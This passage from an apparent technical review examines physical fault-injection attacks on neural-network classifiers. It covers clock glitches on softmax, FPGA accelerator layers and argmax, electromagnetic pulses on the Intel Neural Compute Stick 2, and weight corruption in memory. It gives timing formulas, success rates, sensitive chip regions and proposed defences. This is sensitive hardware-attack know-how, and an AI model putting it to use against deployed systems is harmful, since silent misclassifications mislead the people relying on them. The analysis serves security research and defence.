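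Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 would not detect this attack, because 1, 0 and 0 also add up to 1. Lee and colleagues instead recalculated each exponential before dividing by the sum, and checked how many passes the loop had completed. With these checks, the device stopped in 9,256 of 10,000 attacked classifications. The attacker could still make the device fail, but could almost never cause a wrong label.

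### Steering towards a group of labels

Ordoñez and Yang, in *Derailed* (2024), attacked one step earlier, at the fully connected layer that computes the scores. They targeted AMD's Deep-learning Processing Unit (DPU), an accelerator they ran on an FPGA. The DPU computes scores for up to 16 labels at once, one group after another, so the timing of the glitch determines which group gets wrong scores.

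Faults can raise or lower a label's score. If a fault raises a score close to 127, the maximum for the 8-bit integers used here, the classifier will usually output that label, whatever the picture shows. Lowering a score rarely changes the output, because most of the 1,000 ImageNet labels had no chance of being chosen.

To find the layer, Ordoñez and Yang moved a glitch of two clock cycles through the whole classification and measured accuracy on 300 images at each position. Accuracy fell furthest near the end, to 10% for ResNet-50, 15% for MobileNetV2 and 20% for InceptionV1. They then searched this period in finer steps with 30,000 images, and found that the favoured labels moved steadily through the list as the glitch came later. To aim at label number c out of C, an attacker can therefore calculate the delay:

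```
delay = T_start + (c / C) × (T_end − T_start)
```

T_start and T_end are the times at which the accelerator starts and finishes the layer. For ResNet-50 they were 8.48526 and 8.52270 milliseconds after the start of the classification. An attacker who wants label 464 should wait 8.48526 + 0.464 × 0.03744 = 8.50263 milliseconds. With groups of 16, the glitch affects labels 464 to 479. (The published formula for the range leaves out a multiplication by 16 and would give 29 to 45.)

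Each group takes about 0.6 microseconds, so the attack needs far more precise timing than the experiment by Kučerák and colleagues, where the delays were on the order of a millisecond.

Ordoñez and Yang counted a success whenever the predicted label was in the chosen group. Averaged over three delays, the success rate was 93% for ResNet-50, 92% for MobileNetV2 and 81% for InceptionV1. The glitch clearly steered the output, because without it the predictions were spread evenly over the labels and only about 1.6% would have fallen in any group of 16.

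It did not single out one label within the group. If the 93% were spread evenly over 16 labels, each would appear in about 5.8% of attempts, and an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average to get a particular one. With wrong labels spread evenly over the whole list, it would take about 1,000. The attack thus lies between the two formal definitions, and a more general condition covers all three cases:

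```
f′(x) is in S,   for a set S of wrong labels chosen in advance
```

An attack is targeted if S contains a single label and untargeted if S contains every label except the correct one. Ordoñez and Yang could choose an S with 16 members.

Ordoñez and Yang describe the attack as black-box because the attacker does not know the model's architecture or weights. The attacker can see the accelerator's outputs and knows that it computes the labels in order. In the experiment, the glitching circuit was on the same FPGA as the accelerator, which sent it a trigger signal at the start of every classification. They suggest that a real attacker could detect the start of a classification from the power consumption, but they did not use this method to obtain their success rates.

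Their follow-up paper, *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation* (2024), confirms how much the attack depends on this order. In it, the accelerator computes the groups in a shuffled order unknown to the attacker. A glitch can still corrupt a group, but the attacker can no longer tell which one, so the attack becomes untargeted. To limit the remaining damage, the accelerator recomputes groups with suspiciously high scores. Together, these measures recovered 90–95% of the models' original accuracy and added less than 1.61% to the running time.

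### Skipping a label in argmax

Malik and colleagues attacked the argmax, the last step of their classifier, which also ran on an FPGA and didn't use softmax. A sequential argmax goes through the scores one by one and stores the highest score so far with its label. If a glitch disrupts the comparison for one label, the circuit skips that label, and all the scores stay the same.

The following example uses three pictures and a glitch that always skips "cat":

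| Picture | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "ship" | Normal label | Label with "cat" skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 5 | 3 | 1 | cat | dog |
| Second cat | 5 | 1 | 3 | cat | ship |
| A dog | 3 | 5 | 1 | dog | dog |

The attacker makes the same choice each time, but the two cats get different wrong labels because the replacement is whichever label had the second-highest score for that picture. The dog keeps its label because "cat" did not have the highest score. This matches the report by Malik and colleagues that the attack caused no misclassifications in other classes.

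Someone who knows the model can calculate the second-ranked label for a given picture and so predict which wrong label a glitch will produce. Forcing a different wrong label is harder. To turn the first cat into a "ship", the attacker would have to skip both "cat" and "dog", which takes two glitches. If glitches can only skip labels, reaching the tenth-ranked label takes nine.

Malik and colleagues report a success rate of "80–87% for a targeted class" and a fall in accuracy from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. The success rate equals the fall in accuracy (94.7 − 14.7 = 80 and 94.7 − 7.7 = 87), so it measures how often the correct label disappeared, regardless of what replaced it. The accuracy figures presumably cover only the pictures whose correct label the glitch was meant to skip. They cannot cover a full test set, because skipping one digit throughout would lower accuracy by only about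 ten points.

By the formal definitions, this is an untargeted attack on images of a chosen class, which is why Hommes and colleagues noted in 2026 that "targeted" has a different meaning here. The attacker still needs detailed knowledge of the implementation, specifically when the circuit compares each label, to place a single glitch in the right comparison.

*Shuffled-ArgMax* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that lets the attacker choose the label. It used two voltage glitches, rather than a clock glitch, on a microcontroller running a sequential argmax. The attackers timed the glitches from the chip's power consumption, which showed when the loop moved to the next label and when it recorded a new highest score. On MNIST they could change the result to any other digit, with a success rate of 56.92%. Skipping two labels could only produce the third-ranked one, so the glitches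 probably did more than suppress labels. The success rate is lower than that of Malik and colleagues, but it is for a harder task. Shuffling the order of the comparisons and adding checks on the loop and the result reduced the success rate to zero.

### One word for several kinds of choice

The literature also uses "targeted" for where the attacker injects the fault. Liu, Chang and colleagues describe corrupting "targeted intermediate results", though they did not choose the label the classifier would output. In *Derailed*, Ordoñez and Yang list DeepHammer, a Rowhammer attack that flips between 3 and 24 selected bits, as targeted. In their follow-up, they call a Rowhammer attack untargeted even though it flips the same number of selected bits, because it only reduces the classifier to random guessing. The later classification agrees with the formal definitions, which depend on whether the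 attacker chooses the label, not on how precisely the attacker places the fault.

The table applies those definitions to each attack.

| Experiment | What the attacker chooses | What the device returns | Definition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chang and colleagues, multiplications | When and how often to glitch | A wrong label that the attacker does not control | Untargeted |
| Fukuda and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, softmax | To end the loop after the first pass | The first label in the list | Untargeted; targeted only if the attacker wants the first label |
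| Lee and colleagues, sigmoid with two labels | To swap the two answers | The other label | Both, because only one wrong label exists |
| Ordoñez and Yang, fully connected layer | A group of up to 16 labels | Usually a label from that group | Untargeted; targeted only if the group counts as a single label |
| Malik and colleagues, argmax | Which correct label to skip | Usually the label with the second-highest score | Untargeted, for images of the chosen class |
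| Wu and colleagues, argmax with two voltage glitches | The wrong label | The chosen label in 56.92% of attempts | Targeted |

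## The first black-box experiment on a commercial accelerator

Ordoñez and Yang could steer a glitch towards a group of labels because they knew the order in which the accelerator computed its scores. Someone who buys a finished accelerator usually doesn't have that information. Bhasin, Jap, Ravi, Krček and Picek (2025) tested whether electromagnetic pulses could still cause wrong labels on such a device, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. It is the only ready-made accelerator chip in the overview by Hommes and colleagues; the other targets are microcontrollers and FPGAs. Kučerák and colleagues, who later ran a larger campaign on the same device, describe the two-page paper as a feasibility study.

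### A known model on an unknown machine

The stick plugs into a USB port and contains a Myriad X chip measuring about 8 by 8 millimetres. A few general-purpose cores on the chip control the program and communicate with the host computer, while sixteen vector processors do most of the arithmetic for convolutional layers. The chip also has circuits dedicated to neural networks and its own memory for intermediate results. Intel's OpenVINO software compiles a model for the stick, and the host sends the compiled model over USB. The host then sends images and receives lists of numbers.

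Bhasin and colleagues trained the model, a small classifier for the ten MNIST digits, so they knew its layers and weights. They call the attack black-box because they could not see how the stick ran the model. They did not know which circuit handled a given layer, where on the chip that circuit was, or when it started running.

A real attacker could be in the same position. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) recovered models intended for this stick from its host computer, a Raspberry Pi, using a cold boot attack, which reads what is left in a computer's memory after a restart. The attack did not require knowing how the stick would execute the model.

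An attacker could also apply the pulses without knowing the model, because an untargeted attack only requires a picture of a digit that the stick normally recognises and a check on whether the answer changes. Knowing the model mainly helped afterwards, in working out what a fault might have done.

### Firing without an exact trigger

In the microcontroller experiments, the program signalled that the target instruction was about to run, but with the stick, the host computer sent the trigger. It did so before the image had reached the stick and computation had started, so the trigger did not mark the start of any particular layer. The time the stick took to classify an image also varied, so the same delay after the trigger could correspond to different parts of the computation on different attempts.

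Heat may have added to the variation. The stick has no fan, and Kučerák and colleagues found that it slowed its clock when it overheated, which noticeably changed how often their pulses caused faults. If the clock runs 10% slower, a step that normally comes 1 millisecond after the start comes after 1.11 milliseconds, so a pulse fired at the old delay arrives 0.11 milliseconds too early. Kučerák and colleagues used an external fan to prevent the slowdown, and they list temperature among the influences that the 2025 paper did not examine.

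Bhasin and colleagues dealt with the uncertain timing by firing bursts of pulses. A burst covers a longer period than a single pulse, so it is more likely to include the moment when a fault would change the label. However, each extra pulse also increases the risk of crashing the device.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let w be the length of the sensitive moment and J the length of the period in which it may occur. The attacker fires n pulses, spaced w apart, and each has a probability q of making the device fail. If a pulse that hits the sensitive moment always changes the label unless the device fails, the chance of a misclassification is

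```
P(n) = n × (w / J) × (1 − q)^n      as long as n × w ≤ J
```

Suppose the sensitive moment lasts 10 microseconds and may fall anywhere within a millisecond, and each pulse has a 2% chance of causing a failure. These values are invented for illustration:

| Pulses in the burst | Burst hits the sensitive moment | Device keeps working | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
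| 10 | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| 50 | 50% | 36% | 18% |
| 100 | 100% | 13% | 13% |

A burst of 50 pulses does much better than a single pulse, but a burst of 100 does worse than one of 50. The best length is roughly 1/q pulses, if that many fit in the uncertain period. Real pulses are unlikely to be this independent, since an early one may leave an error that changes the effect of the next.

When a burst produces a wrong label, the attacker also cannot tell which pulse caused it or whether several contributed. This matters little for an untargeted attack, but it makes finding the sensitive layer much harder.

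### Ten million injections, then a retest

The team also had to find out where to hold the coil, so they tried 49 positions in a 7 × 7 grid. If the grid spanned the whole chip, neighbouring positions would have been about 1.3 millimetres apart. Gaine and colleagues could cause instruction skips on their microcontroller only within an area of 0.2 by 0.1 millimetres, which a grid this coarse could easily miss. Such wide spacing would work on the stick only if its sensitive areas were larger or the coil's field spread far enough to reach them.

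Bhasin and colleagues made roughly 10 million injections, or about 200,000 per grid position if spread evenly. Most of the resulting faults were device failures, possibly because the chip depends on a few cores for control and communication. An error in those cores can stop the whole chip, whereas an error in the arithmetic may have no visible effect.

They then repeated the attack 100 times with settings that the search had found:

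| Outcome of the retest | Share |
|---|---|
| No successful fault | 47% |
| System error | 32% |
| Misclassification | 21% |

Even with selected settings, system errors were more common than wrong labels, making up three fifths of the 53% of attempts that had either effect. An attacker who wants the stick to keep working while it gives wrong answers would therefore often crash it and reveal the attack.

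The best-known number from the experiment, 21%, comes from the retest. Hommes and colleagues describe it as the share of injections that succeeded, which is easy to misread as applying to the whole search, where it would mean about 2.1 million misclassifications. The figure estimates how often the attack works after someone has found promising settings, and gives little information about how hard those settings were to find.

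The paper does not make clear whether the 100 repetitions used one setting or several. If they used one, 21% is the success rate at that position, timing and pulse strength. If they used several, 21% is an average that could include a setting that worked half the time and others that hardly worked. An attacker would then do better by using only the best setting.

The number of images the team used is also unclear. Faults can more easily change the label of an image that the classifier recognises by a narrow margin, so a result from a single image may not apply to the rest of MNIST. With only 100 attempts, the true rate could also be several percentage points higher or lower than the measured rate.

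### Two wrong answers for the digit 5

Bhasin and colleagues give two examples of faulty outputs for a picture of a 5. Without a fault, the stick gave the correct digit a score of 0.98.

| | Score for digit 5 | Highest-scoring wrong digit | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.98 | At most 0.02 | 5 |
| One fault | 0 | Digit 2, with a score of 1 | 2 |
| Another fault | 0.24 | Digit 3, with a score of 0.34 | 3 |

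Both faults are untargeted successes and silent misclassifications. The first answer appears completely reliable, while the second is doubtful. If a program using the stick rejected every answer with a score below 0.5, it would discard the second but accept the first. Such a check would catch some faults but miss those that produce the most confident errors.

If the scores are softmax probabilities, it is possible to work out how far the faults must have moved the underlying logits. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Before the fault, digit 5 led every other digit by at least

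```
ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.9
```

In the second example, digit 3 leads digit 5 by ln(0.34 / 0.24), or 0.35. Adding the original gap shows that the fault shifted the difference between the two by at least 4.2. The shift was larger in the first example. A probability that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so digit 2 leads digit 5 by at least ln(0.995 / 0.005), or 5.3. Adding the original gap again gives a shift of at least 9.2.

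The second output also shows that the fault did more than raise the logit for digit 3. If that had been the only change, the other nine digits would have kept their proportions, and digit 5 would have had at least 98% of the probability not assigned to digit 3. With digit 3 at 0.34, digit 5 would have been at 0.65 or more and would have remained the label. Its actual probability was 0.24, so the fault must have lowered the logit for 5 relative to several other digits.

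It could have done so by changing one number. Lowering only the logit for digit 5, by about 5.0, reduces its probability from 0.98 to 0.24. Digit 3 then reaches 0.34 if it started at about 0.009, a little under half of the remaining 0.02. That is plausible for a handwritten 5 that looks somewhat like a 3. Smaller changes to all ten logits could produce the same output.

### Which layer the faults hit

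Hommes and colleagues report that the successful faults were in the fully connected and convolutional layers. In a final fully connected layer, the logit for digit k is

```
z_k = b_k + w_k1 × a_1 + w_k2 × a_2 + ... + w_kn × a_n
```

where b_k is the bias, the a's are the activations from the previous layer and the w's are the weights. An error in one of the weights or in the bias for digit 2 changes only the logit for digit 2. If it raises that logit far enough, the output is a 2 with near certainty. An error in the bias for digit 5 could likewise lower only its logit and produce the second output.

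An error in a convolutional layer affects the output less directly, because the layer's results pass through the rest of the network. If a wrong activation a_i reaches the final layer and is too large by d, the logit for each digit k changes by w_ki × d. A moderate d can shift several logits slightly and leave an undecided result, such as 0.34 against 0.24. A very large d again gives near certainty, this time for the digit with the highest weight for that activation.

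Both kinds of layer can therefore produce both outputs, so a score of 1 is evidence of a large error but does not show where it occurred. Nobody could read the stick's internal values to check whether a particular weight or activation had changed, and the uncertain timing and the bursts make it difficult to infer the layer from the moment of the pulse. The attribution to particular layers is much weaker than in the 2018 laser experiment, where the team could match the time of a successful shot to a line of code.

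Bhasin and colleagues later used simulation to compare the layers of several networks and found that the fully connected layer might be the most vulnerable. A simulation avoids the problem of attribution because the researcher chooses which number to corrupt. But as Kučerák and colleagues point out, simulated bit flips in weights and activations cannot reproduce errors in program control or the effect of a pulse on data moving through the chip. The ranking of layers may therefore hold for errors in stored numbers and still fail to predict the mixture of wrong labels and system errors on a real stick.

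### Changed scores with the same label

Some faults changed the output values without changing the label. This is unsurprising, because digit 5 started with a lead of at least 3.9.

Such faults do not count as successful attacks, but they are useful to an attacker who can see all ten scores. They show that a pulse reached the computation without crashing the device, so similar settings may be worth trying. An attacker who sees only the label can't distinguish them from pulses that had no effect. Finding settings that work is therefore harder on a product that reports only the label, even if its chip is equally easy to disturb.

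### What "repeatable" can mean here

In the abstract, Bhasin and colleagues claim "repeatable misclassifications", but they also say that poor synchronisation between the pulses and the computation lowers repeatability. The two statements are compatible if "repeatable" means that wrong labels keep occurring when the attack is repeated. A rate of 21% in 100 attempts supports the claim in this sense for the settings they retested, which they had selected because they had worked before.

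The retest does not show that the same pulse produces the same error each time, which would be a much stronger claim. Nearly four fifths of the attempts produced no misclassification, and the two examples, in which a 5 became a 2 and a 3, show that more than one wrong label was possible. Gaine and colleagues had an exact trigger, and their laser attacks closely matched their simulations. A comparable match was not possible on the stick, where each attempt could disturb a different step.

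Hommes and colleagues accordingly rate the attack's precision as low and list it as untargeted. They also classify its effect as "data modification", a term they reserve for changes the attacker can control. Their term for uncontrolled changes, "data corruption", seems to fit these results better, because Bhasin and colleagues could not choose which wrong digit the classifier gave or verify which value they had altered.

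The paper also did not examine whether a fault outlasted the classification during which it occurred, as Kučerák and colleagues note. Their later campaign found corruption that persisted until they reloaded the model. If the same thing happened in 2025 and the model stayed loaded between attempts, one successful burst could have caused several wrong labels in a row, which would look like repeated successes.

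## The 2026 follow-up with ImageNet classifiers

Kučerák and colleagues ruled out this kind of carry-over by reloading the model between trials. They also fired a single pulse per trial, whereas the 2025 team had used bursts. They replaced the digit classifier with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, which sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The two ResNets have 18 and 50 layers, with shortcuts that carry data past some of them. VGG-11 is an older design, a plain sequence of convolutional layers followed by large fully connected ones. The setting was again black-box, with known models.

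The 2026 follow-up is presented as a reliability study, with the pulse standing in for disturbances such as radiation or electrical interference. Each trial therefore measured accuracy on 512 pictures, whereas an attacker might care about only one.

### One trial, step by step

Two computers ran the experiment. A laptop moved the coil and fired the pulse generator, while a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, sent pictures to the stick and collected the answers. The Pi could also switch the stick's USB power off and on, which the team needed because some pulses left the stick unresponsive. A trial went as follows:

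1. The Pi loads the model onto the stick.
2. The stick classifies a reference image, and the software compares the label with a stored one. If they differ, the team discards the trial and restarts the stick.
3. The laptop moves the coil into position and charges the pulse generator.
4. The stick classifies 512 images, one at a time. The laptop fires one pulse, either a second after the classifications start or a second before.
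5. The software logs the accuracy, the pulse settings, the elapsed time and any error the stick reported.
6. The Pi reloads the model for the next trial.

Every trial used the same 512 images from ImageNet's validation set, so a change in accuracy could not come from a different choice of images. The stick also had to pass the reference check before each pulse, which confirmed that the model had loaded correctly.

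In the trials with a pulse during classification, most of the images came after the pulse. *Edge Devices Inference Performance Comparison* (Tobiasz, Graszka and colleagues, 2023) reports about 26 images per second for ResNet-50 without its final layer on the same type of stick. At that speed, 512 images take about 20 seconds, and about 486 of them come after a pulse fired at one second. A fault that spoils one classification therefore hardly changes the accuracy of such a trial, while a fault that persists affects nearly every image.

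Before these trials, the team searched for working settings in about 16,000 trials. A grid would have had too many combinations, so they used an optimisation program that chose each new combination based on the results so far and favoured settings that changed the accuracy. From these results they picked settings that often changed the accuracy but seldom made the stick fail. They then kept those settings fixed and ran 256 trials for each model at each of the two timings, 1,536 in all. They did not estimate fault rates from the search because it was designed to find faults, which would have biased the estimates. The fixed trials avoid that bias, but they measure fault rates at settings the team had chosen because they often changed the accuracy.

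### Four possible outcomes

Let A₀ be the model's top-1 accuracy without a pulse, meaning the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct, and let A be its accuracy in a trial. Kučerák and colleagues sorted the trials as follows:

```
unchanged:               |A − A₀| ≤ 0.01
minor change:            0.01 < |A − A₀| ≤ 0.50
major persistent loss:   A₀ − A > 0.50, lasting until a reload of the model
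device failure:          no valid result, so A does not exist
```

Device failures include hangs, lost USB connections and error messages from Intel's software. The Pi had to turn the stick's power off and on after a device failure, but a reload was enough after a major loss.

The thresholds are easier to picture as numbers of correctly classified images out of 512:

| Model | No pulse | Unchanged | Minor change | Major loss |
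|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 369 | 364–374 | 113–363, or over 374 | 0–112 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 395–405 | 144–394, or over 405 | 0–143 |
| VGG-11 | 363 | 358–368 | 107–357, or over 368 | 0–106 |

The "minor" category is broad enough to include a pulse that makes ResNet-50 misclassify 250 more images than usual. The team chose the upper threshold after seeing that the ResNet results formed two clusters, one near normal accuracy and one near zero. Hardly any ResNet trials fell in between, so the exact threshold makes little difference for the two ResNet models. VGG-11 had many more trials in the middle, so its counts depend more on the threshold.

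Kučerák and colleagues describe one type of minor change as typically affecting one or two of the 512 images, but they define a minor change as a difference of at least six. Under that definition, a trial with one or two extra errors would count as unchanged. An untargeted attack needs only one wrong label, so some of the "unchanged" trials may contain successful attacks.

According to the same passage, some small changes persisted through the rest of the trial. This would fit damage to a weight or instruction that matters for only a few images. Others affected a single classification, and the image received its normal label the next time. This would fit an error in an activation.

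### Collapses, crashes and the differences between models

All 1,536 trials used the same coil position and pulse strength.

| Model | Time of pulse | Unchanged | Minor change | Major persistent loss | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 s after start | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 s after start | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | 1 s after start | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 s before start | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
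| ResNet-50 | 1 s before start | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | 1 s before start | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

Depending on the model and timing, 18% to 31% of trials ended in a major persistent loss, in which accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the Pi reloaded the model. Reloading restored normal accuracy in every case. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to between 2% and 3%, or about 10 to 15 correct images out of 512. The undisturbed model classified 400 correctly, so one pulse caused at least 385 silent misclassifications.

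Because the faults on the stick persist, one successful pulse could spoil every result until the next reload, which may be a long time away in many applications. The laser attack on weights by Dumont and colleagues, by contrast, needed new faults for every picture, so the attacker had to stay beside the device.

The two ResNets nearly always either kept their normal accuracy, collapsed or failed. With the pulse fired during classification, they had eight minor changes between them, compared with 41 for VGG-11. Kučerák and colleagues suspect that VGG-11's large fully connected layers explain the difference. In a layer with many inputs, one corrupted value may have too little effect to ruin every prediction, so the network still recognises some images.

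Bhasin and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded from simulations that fully connected layers might be a network's most vulnerable layers. Both findings could be right if faults in these layers often change individual labels but seldom corrupt all of them at once. Testing this on the stick would require pulses timed precisely enough to hit a chosen layer.

Kučerák and colleagues also argue that system builders could reduce the risk of silent errors by choosing a suitable model. The counts are only weak evidence for which model to choose, because VGG-11 had the fewest collapses of the three models with the pulse during classification but the most with the earlier pulse. The map of sensitive spots also came from trials with ResNet-50, so the fixed settings may suit that model better than the others. A fair ranking would need a separate search for the best settings for each model.

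The team also ran ResNet-50 with several images queued at once, which is closer to how a product would use the stick. In a separate comparison at slightly different settings, about 48% of pulses during classification caused device failures with queued images, against about 25% with one image at a time. Persistent collapses were less frequent with queued images. When pulses were fired before classification, the failure rate was also lower with queued images. Nearly all completed trials with queued images deviated from normal accuracy, but these trials used only 128 images, too few to count small changes reliably.

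### Pulses before the first image

When a pulse is fired one second before classification starts, the stick has a model loaded but no picture to process. There are no activations to corrupt, so any wrong labels that follow must come from something the stick has stored. These early pulses still produced 47 collapses for ResNet-18 and 68 for ResNet-50, similar to the 61 and 79 from pulses during classification.

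Neither ResNet had any minor changes with the earlier pulse. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that stored faults in these networks either affect a part with little influence or break one that most predictions depend on. But VGG-11 had 60 minor changes, so damage to stored data can also cause a partial loss of accuracy.

When running VGG-11, the stick failed in 30 trials with the earlier pulse and 103 with the later one. The team has no confirmed explanation. An idle chip has less control activity to disrupt, which might explain the drop, but failures should then also have fallen for ResNet-50, and they rose from 48 to 50. VGG-11 also collapsed more often with the earlier pulse, 75 times against 48, partly because fewer device failures left more trials in which a collapse could show up.

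These counts come from a spot the team already knew to be sensitive. When they fired pulses at 2,750 random points before classification, at a constant voltage, only three caused a clear collapse. A corresponding scan during classification found many more sensitive points. An attacker targeting an idle stick would therefore have to aim more carefully, but could largely ignore timing.

The result also undermines the common safeguard of checking a model once when loading it. In every trial the model had passed the reference check before the pulse, and the damage came afterwards.

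### Two sensitive regions

To map the chip, the team moved a 1-millimetre-wide coil across it while the stick ran ResNet-50. Minor changes and collapses clustered in two regions on the left and right, about 7 millimetres apart, nearly the chip's full width. Between the two regions, most of the pulses that had an effect caused device failures. The trials in the table used settings from the right-hand region. The same pattern appeared when the stick processed several queued images at once.

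Kučerák and colleagues suggest that the circuits for program control and communication are in the middle of the chip, with arithmetic units and memory on either side. A pulse in the middle would then stop the chip, while one at the side would corrupt numbers but let it keep running. The layout is a guess, since the team measured only where each outcome occurred.

Tests with a wider coil, 4 millimetres across, gave the idea some support. The coil's field covered a large part of the chip. It caused collapses only with weak pulses, and at higher voltages every pulse that had an effect made the device fail. This would be expected if a strong, wide pulse always reached some circuit the chip needs to keep running. It may also help explain why device failures dominated the 2025 search, if that search's grid included the middle of the chip.

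### A biased classifier and a stuck one

The team recorded the stick's full output for 22 ResNet-50 collapses. Ten left the classifier biased towards some classes, and twelve left it stuck on a single class, which differed between events. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of collapse.

| | Intact model | Biased (10 events) | Stuck (12 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | About −10 to 30 | About the same | Up to ±1,023.5 |
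| Different labels predicted | About 640 | About 350 | 1 |
| Share of the most frequent label | 0.4% | About 8% | 100% |
| Agreement with the reloaded model | 100% | About 23% | Chance level |

In the stuck form, scores reached the largest and smallest values the number format allowed. For one picture, 41 classes scored near the maximum and 34 near the minimum. Extreme scores for so many classes suggest that a very large error had spread through the network, and they mean the picture could have little influence on the answer.

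In the biased form, a picture could still affect its label, but the classifier agreed with the reloaded model on fewer than a quarter of the images. Because the labels varied and the scores looked normal, someone watching the output might not notice anything wrong without checking the labels against the pictures.

The figure of about 640 different labels cannot come from the usual 512 images, because a classifier gives each image only one top label. The team must have used a larger set for these recordings. If the predictions of the intact model were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the expected number of different labels for N images would be

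```
1000 × (1 − (1 − 1/1000)^N)
```

which reaches 640 at about 1,020 images. The recordings may therefore have covered roughly 1,000 images, or more if some classes came up more often than others.

After a collapse, ResNet-50 still classified between 2% and 3% of images correctly in the main trials, although a classifier stuck on one class should get only about 0.1% of ImageNet images right. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that some corrupted outputs kept part of their original structure, which could be true of the biased form but not the stuck one.

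Another explanation is that the classifier gave the remaining correct answers before the pulse. At the speed that Tobiasz and colleagues measured, the stick would have finished about 26 images in the first second. With its usual accuracy of 78%, ResNet-50 would have got about 20 of them right, which is 4% of 512. Finishing 13 to 20 images in that second would be enough to produce the 2–3% that the team observed, and their Raspberry Pi may well have been slower than the desktop computer used in the speed tests. The trials with earlier pulses could test this explanation, because a stuck classifier should score close to zero in them.

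The biased form is harder to reconcile with the main trials. If the 23% agreement with the reloaded model were spread evenly over correctly and incorrectly classified images, accuracy would be about 0.23 × 0.78, or 18%. Accuracy could be as low as 1% only if nearly all the agreement fell on images that the intact model gets wrong, which is unlikely. The larger image set does not resolve the discrepancy, so the 23% figure warrants some caution.

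### What the pulse may have damaged

Reloading the model always restored its accuracy, so the faults did not permanently damage the chip. They could have corrupted the weights, the compiled instructions or the configuration data.

Kučerák and colleagues use the two forms of collapse to narrow the possible causes slightly. For the stuck form, they suggest an error early enough in the computation to grow until the scores hit their limits. For the biased form, they suggest damage to the final layers' weights, to the features those layers receive, or to configuration data. These hypotheses fit the outputs, but testing them would require reading out the intermediate results after a collapse and finding the first layer where they are wrong. The team plans to do this with a modified version of Intel's software.

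Their terminology can make the cause sound more certain than it is. They liken a persistent collapse to a single-event upset, which in radiation research means that a particle flips a stored bit. They liken a device failure to a single-event functional interrupt, in which a particle stops a device from working properly. Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022) used these terms differently in *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*. At NASA, they irradiated the same type of stick with heavy ions and protons, and saw both persistent wrong classifications and hangs. They called both functional interrupts, and used "upset" for changes in the scores that might or might not alter the label.

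Under NASA's usage, a persistent collapse would not count as an upset. Nobody has observed a flipped bit causing one, and Casey and colleagues could not locate the sensitive circuits because too little of the chip's design is public. Their tests show that magnetic pulses are not the only cause of persistent misclassification on this stick.

A single-layer network might make it easier to see where errors caused by electromagnetic pulses start, since an error in its output has not passed through dozens of further layers. In *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*, Badat (2025) exposed the same chip to protons and ran a single-layer network designed to trace how errors spread, alongside an ordinary object detector. Like the 2026 team, Badat could communicate with the chip only through its normal software interface. Recurring errors pointed to possible weak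 points in the chip's firmware, its built-in control software.

### Detecting each outcome

Kučerák and colleagues propose a different check for each kind of fault. All the checks run on the host computer and need no changes to the stick, but the team has not yet measured how well they would work in a deployed system.

A watchdog timer is enough to handle device failures. It raises an alarm if the stick takes longer than its slowest normal classification. In the experiment, the Pi waited five seconds, then switched the stick's power off and on and reloaded the model, which recovered the stick from every device failure.

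A watchdog cannot detect a collapse, because the answers still arrive on time. The host cannot compare the loaded weights with a clean copy either, because Intel's software offers no way to read them back. The team therefore proposes that the host regularly send a reference image with a known label and reload the model if the answer is wrong. At 26 images per second, a check once a minute would still let through up to about 1,560 results before the host detected the fault.

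One reference image may not be enough, because a corrupted classifier can still get it right. A stuck classifier would do so only if it happened to be stuck on that image's label. A biased one agreed with the reloaded model on about 23% of images, so if the reference images behave like average ones and independently of each other, the chance that all k of them miss the fault is

```
0.23^k = 23% for one image, 5.3% for two, 1.2% for three
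```

Kučerák and colleagues also suggest comparing the full set of scores with stored values, which would reveal many faults that leave the top label unchanged. Their recordings point to a simpler, partial check. The stuck form produces scores near 1,000, far outside the normal range of −10 to 30, so a host that sees the raw scores could recognise it from any ordinary picture. This check would miss the biased form, whose scores look normal.

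Minor changes are the hardest to catch, since a fault that affects a few images in 512 probably won't affect the reference images. For these faults, the team recommends redundant inference, in which two separate accelerators classify each image and the host checks whether their labels differ. With three or more accelerators, the host can take the majority label. This method also catches collapses, but it requires extra hardware and can slow down classification.

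Kučerák and colleagues expect the same defences to work against a deliberate attacker. Unlike radiation or interference, however, an attacker can pulse two accelerators in turn. If both collapsed, their labels would still often differ, because even identical pulses produced different wrong labels, and the host would detect the fault. But with two of three accelerators corrupted, a majority vote could no longer be relied on to recover the correct label. An attacker could also pulse the device again after every reload, so that it stopped giving silent wrong answers but spent much of its time out of service.

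## Faults in stored weights: electromagnetic pulses on memory and Rowhammer

Nobody could read the memory of the Neural Compute Stick 2 to see what a pulse had damaged. A researcher can avoid this problem by attacking a memory chip that holds only weights and comparing its contents before and after the fault. Breier and colleagues did this in *The Weight of a Bit* to test how the number format of the weights affects the damage.

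Rowhammer can also corrupt stored weights. Because these faults persist, researchers usually report the success of both electromagnetic pulse and Rowhammer attacks as the drop in accuracy on a test set.

### One pulse on a memory chip

The target was a 4-megabyte SRAM chip, a type of memory that keeps its contents only while it has power. The team used ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, each in four number formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. Since the models were too large for the chip, they cut the weights into chunks of up to 4 MB and attacked one chunk at a time:

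1. A computer writes a chunk of weights to the memory chip.
2. A pulse generator fires a single pulse through a coil held 1 millimetre above the chip.
3. The computer reads the chunk back and inserts it into an otherwise intact copy of the model.
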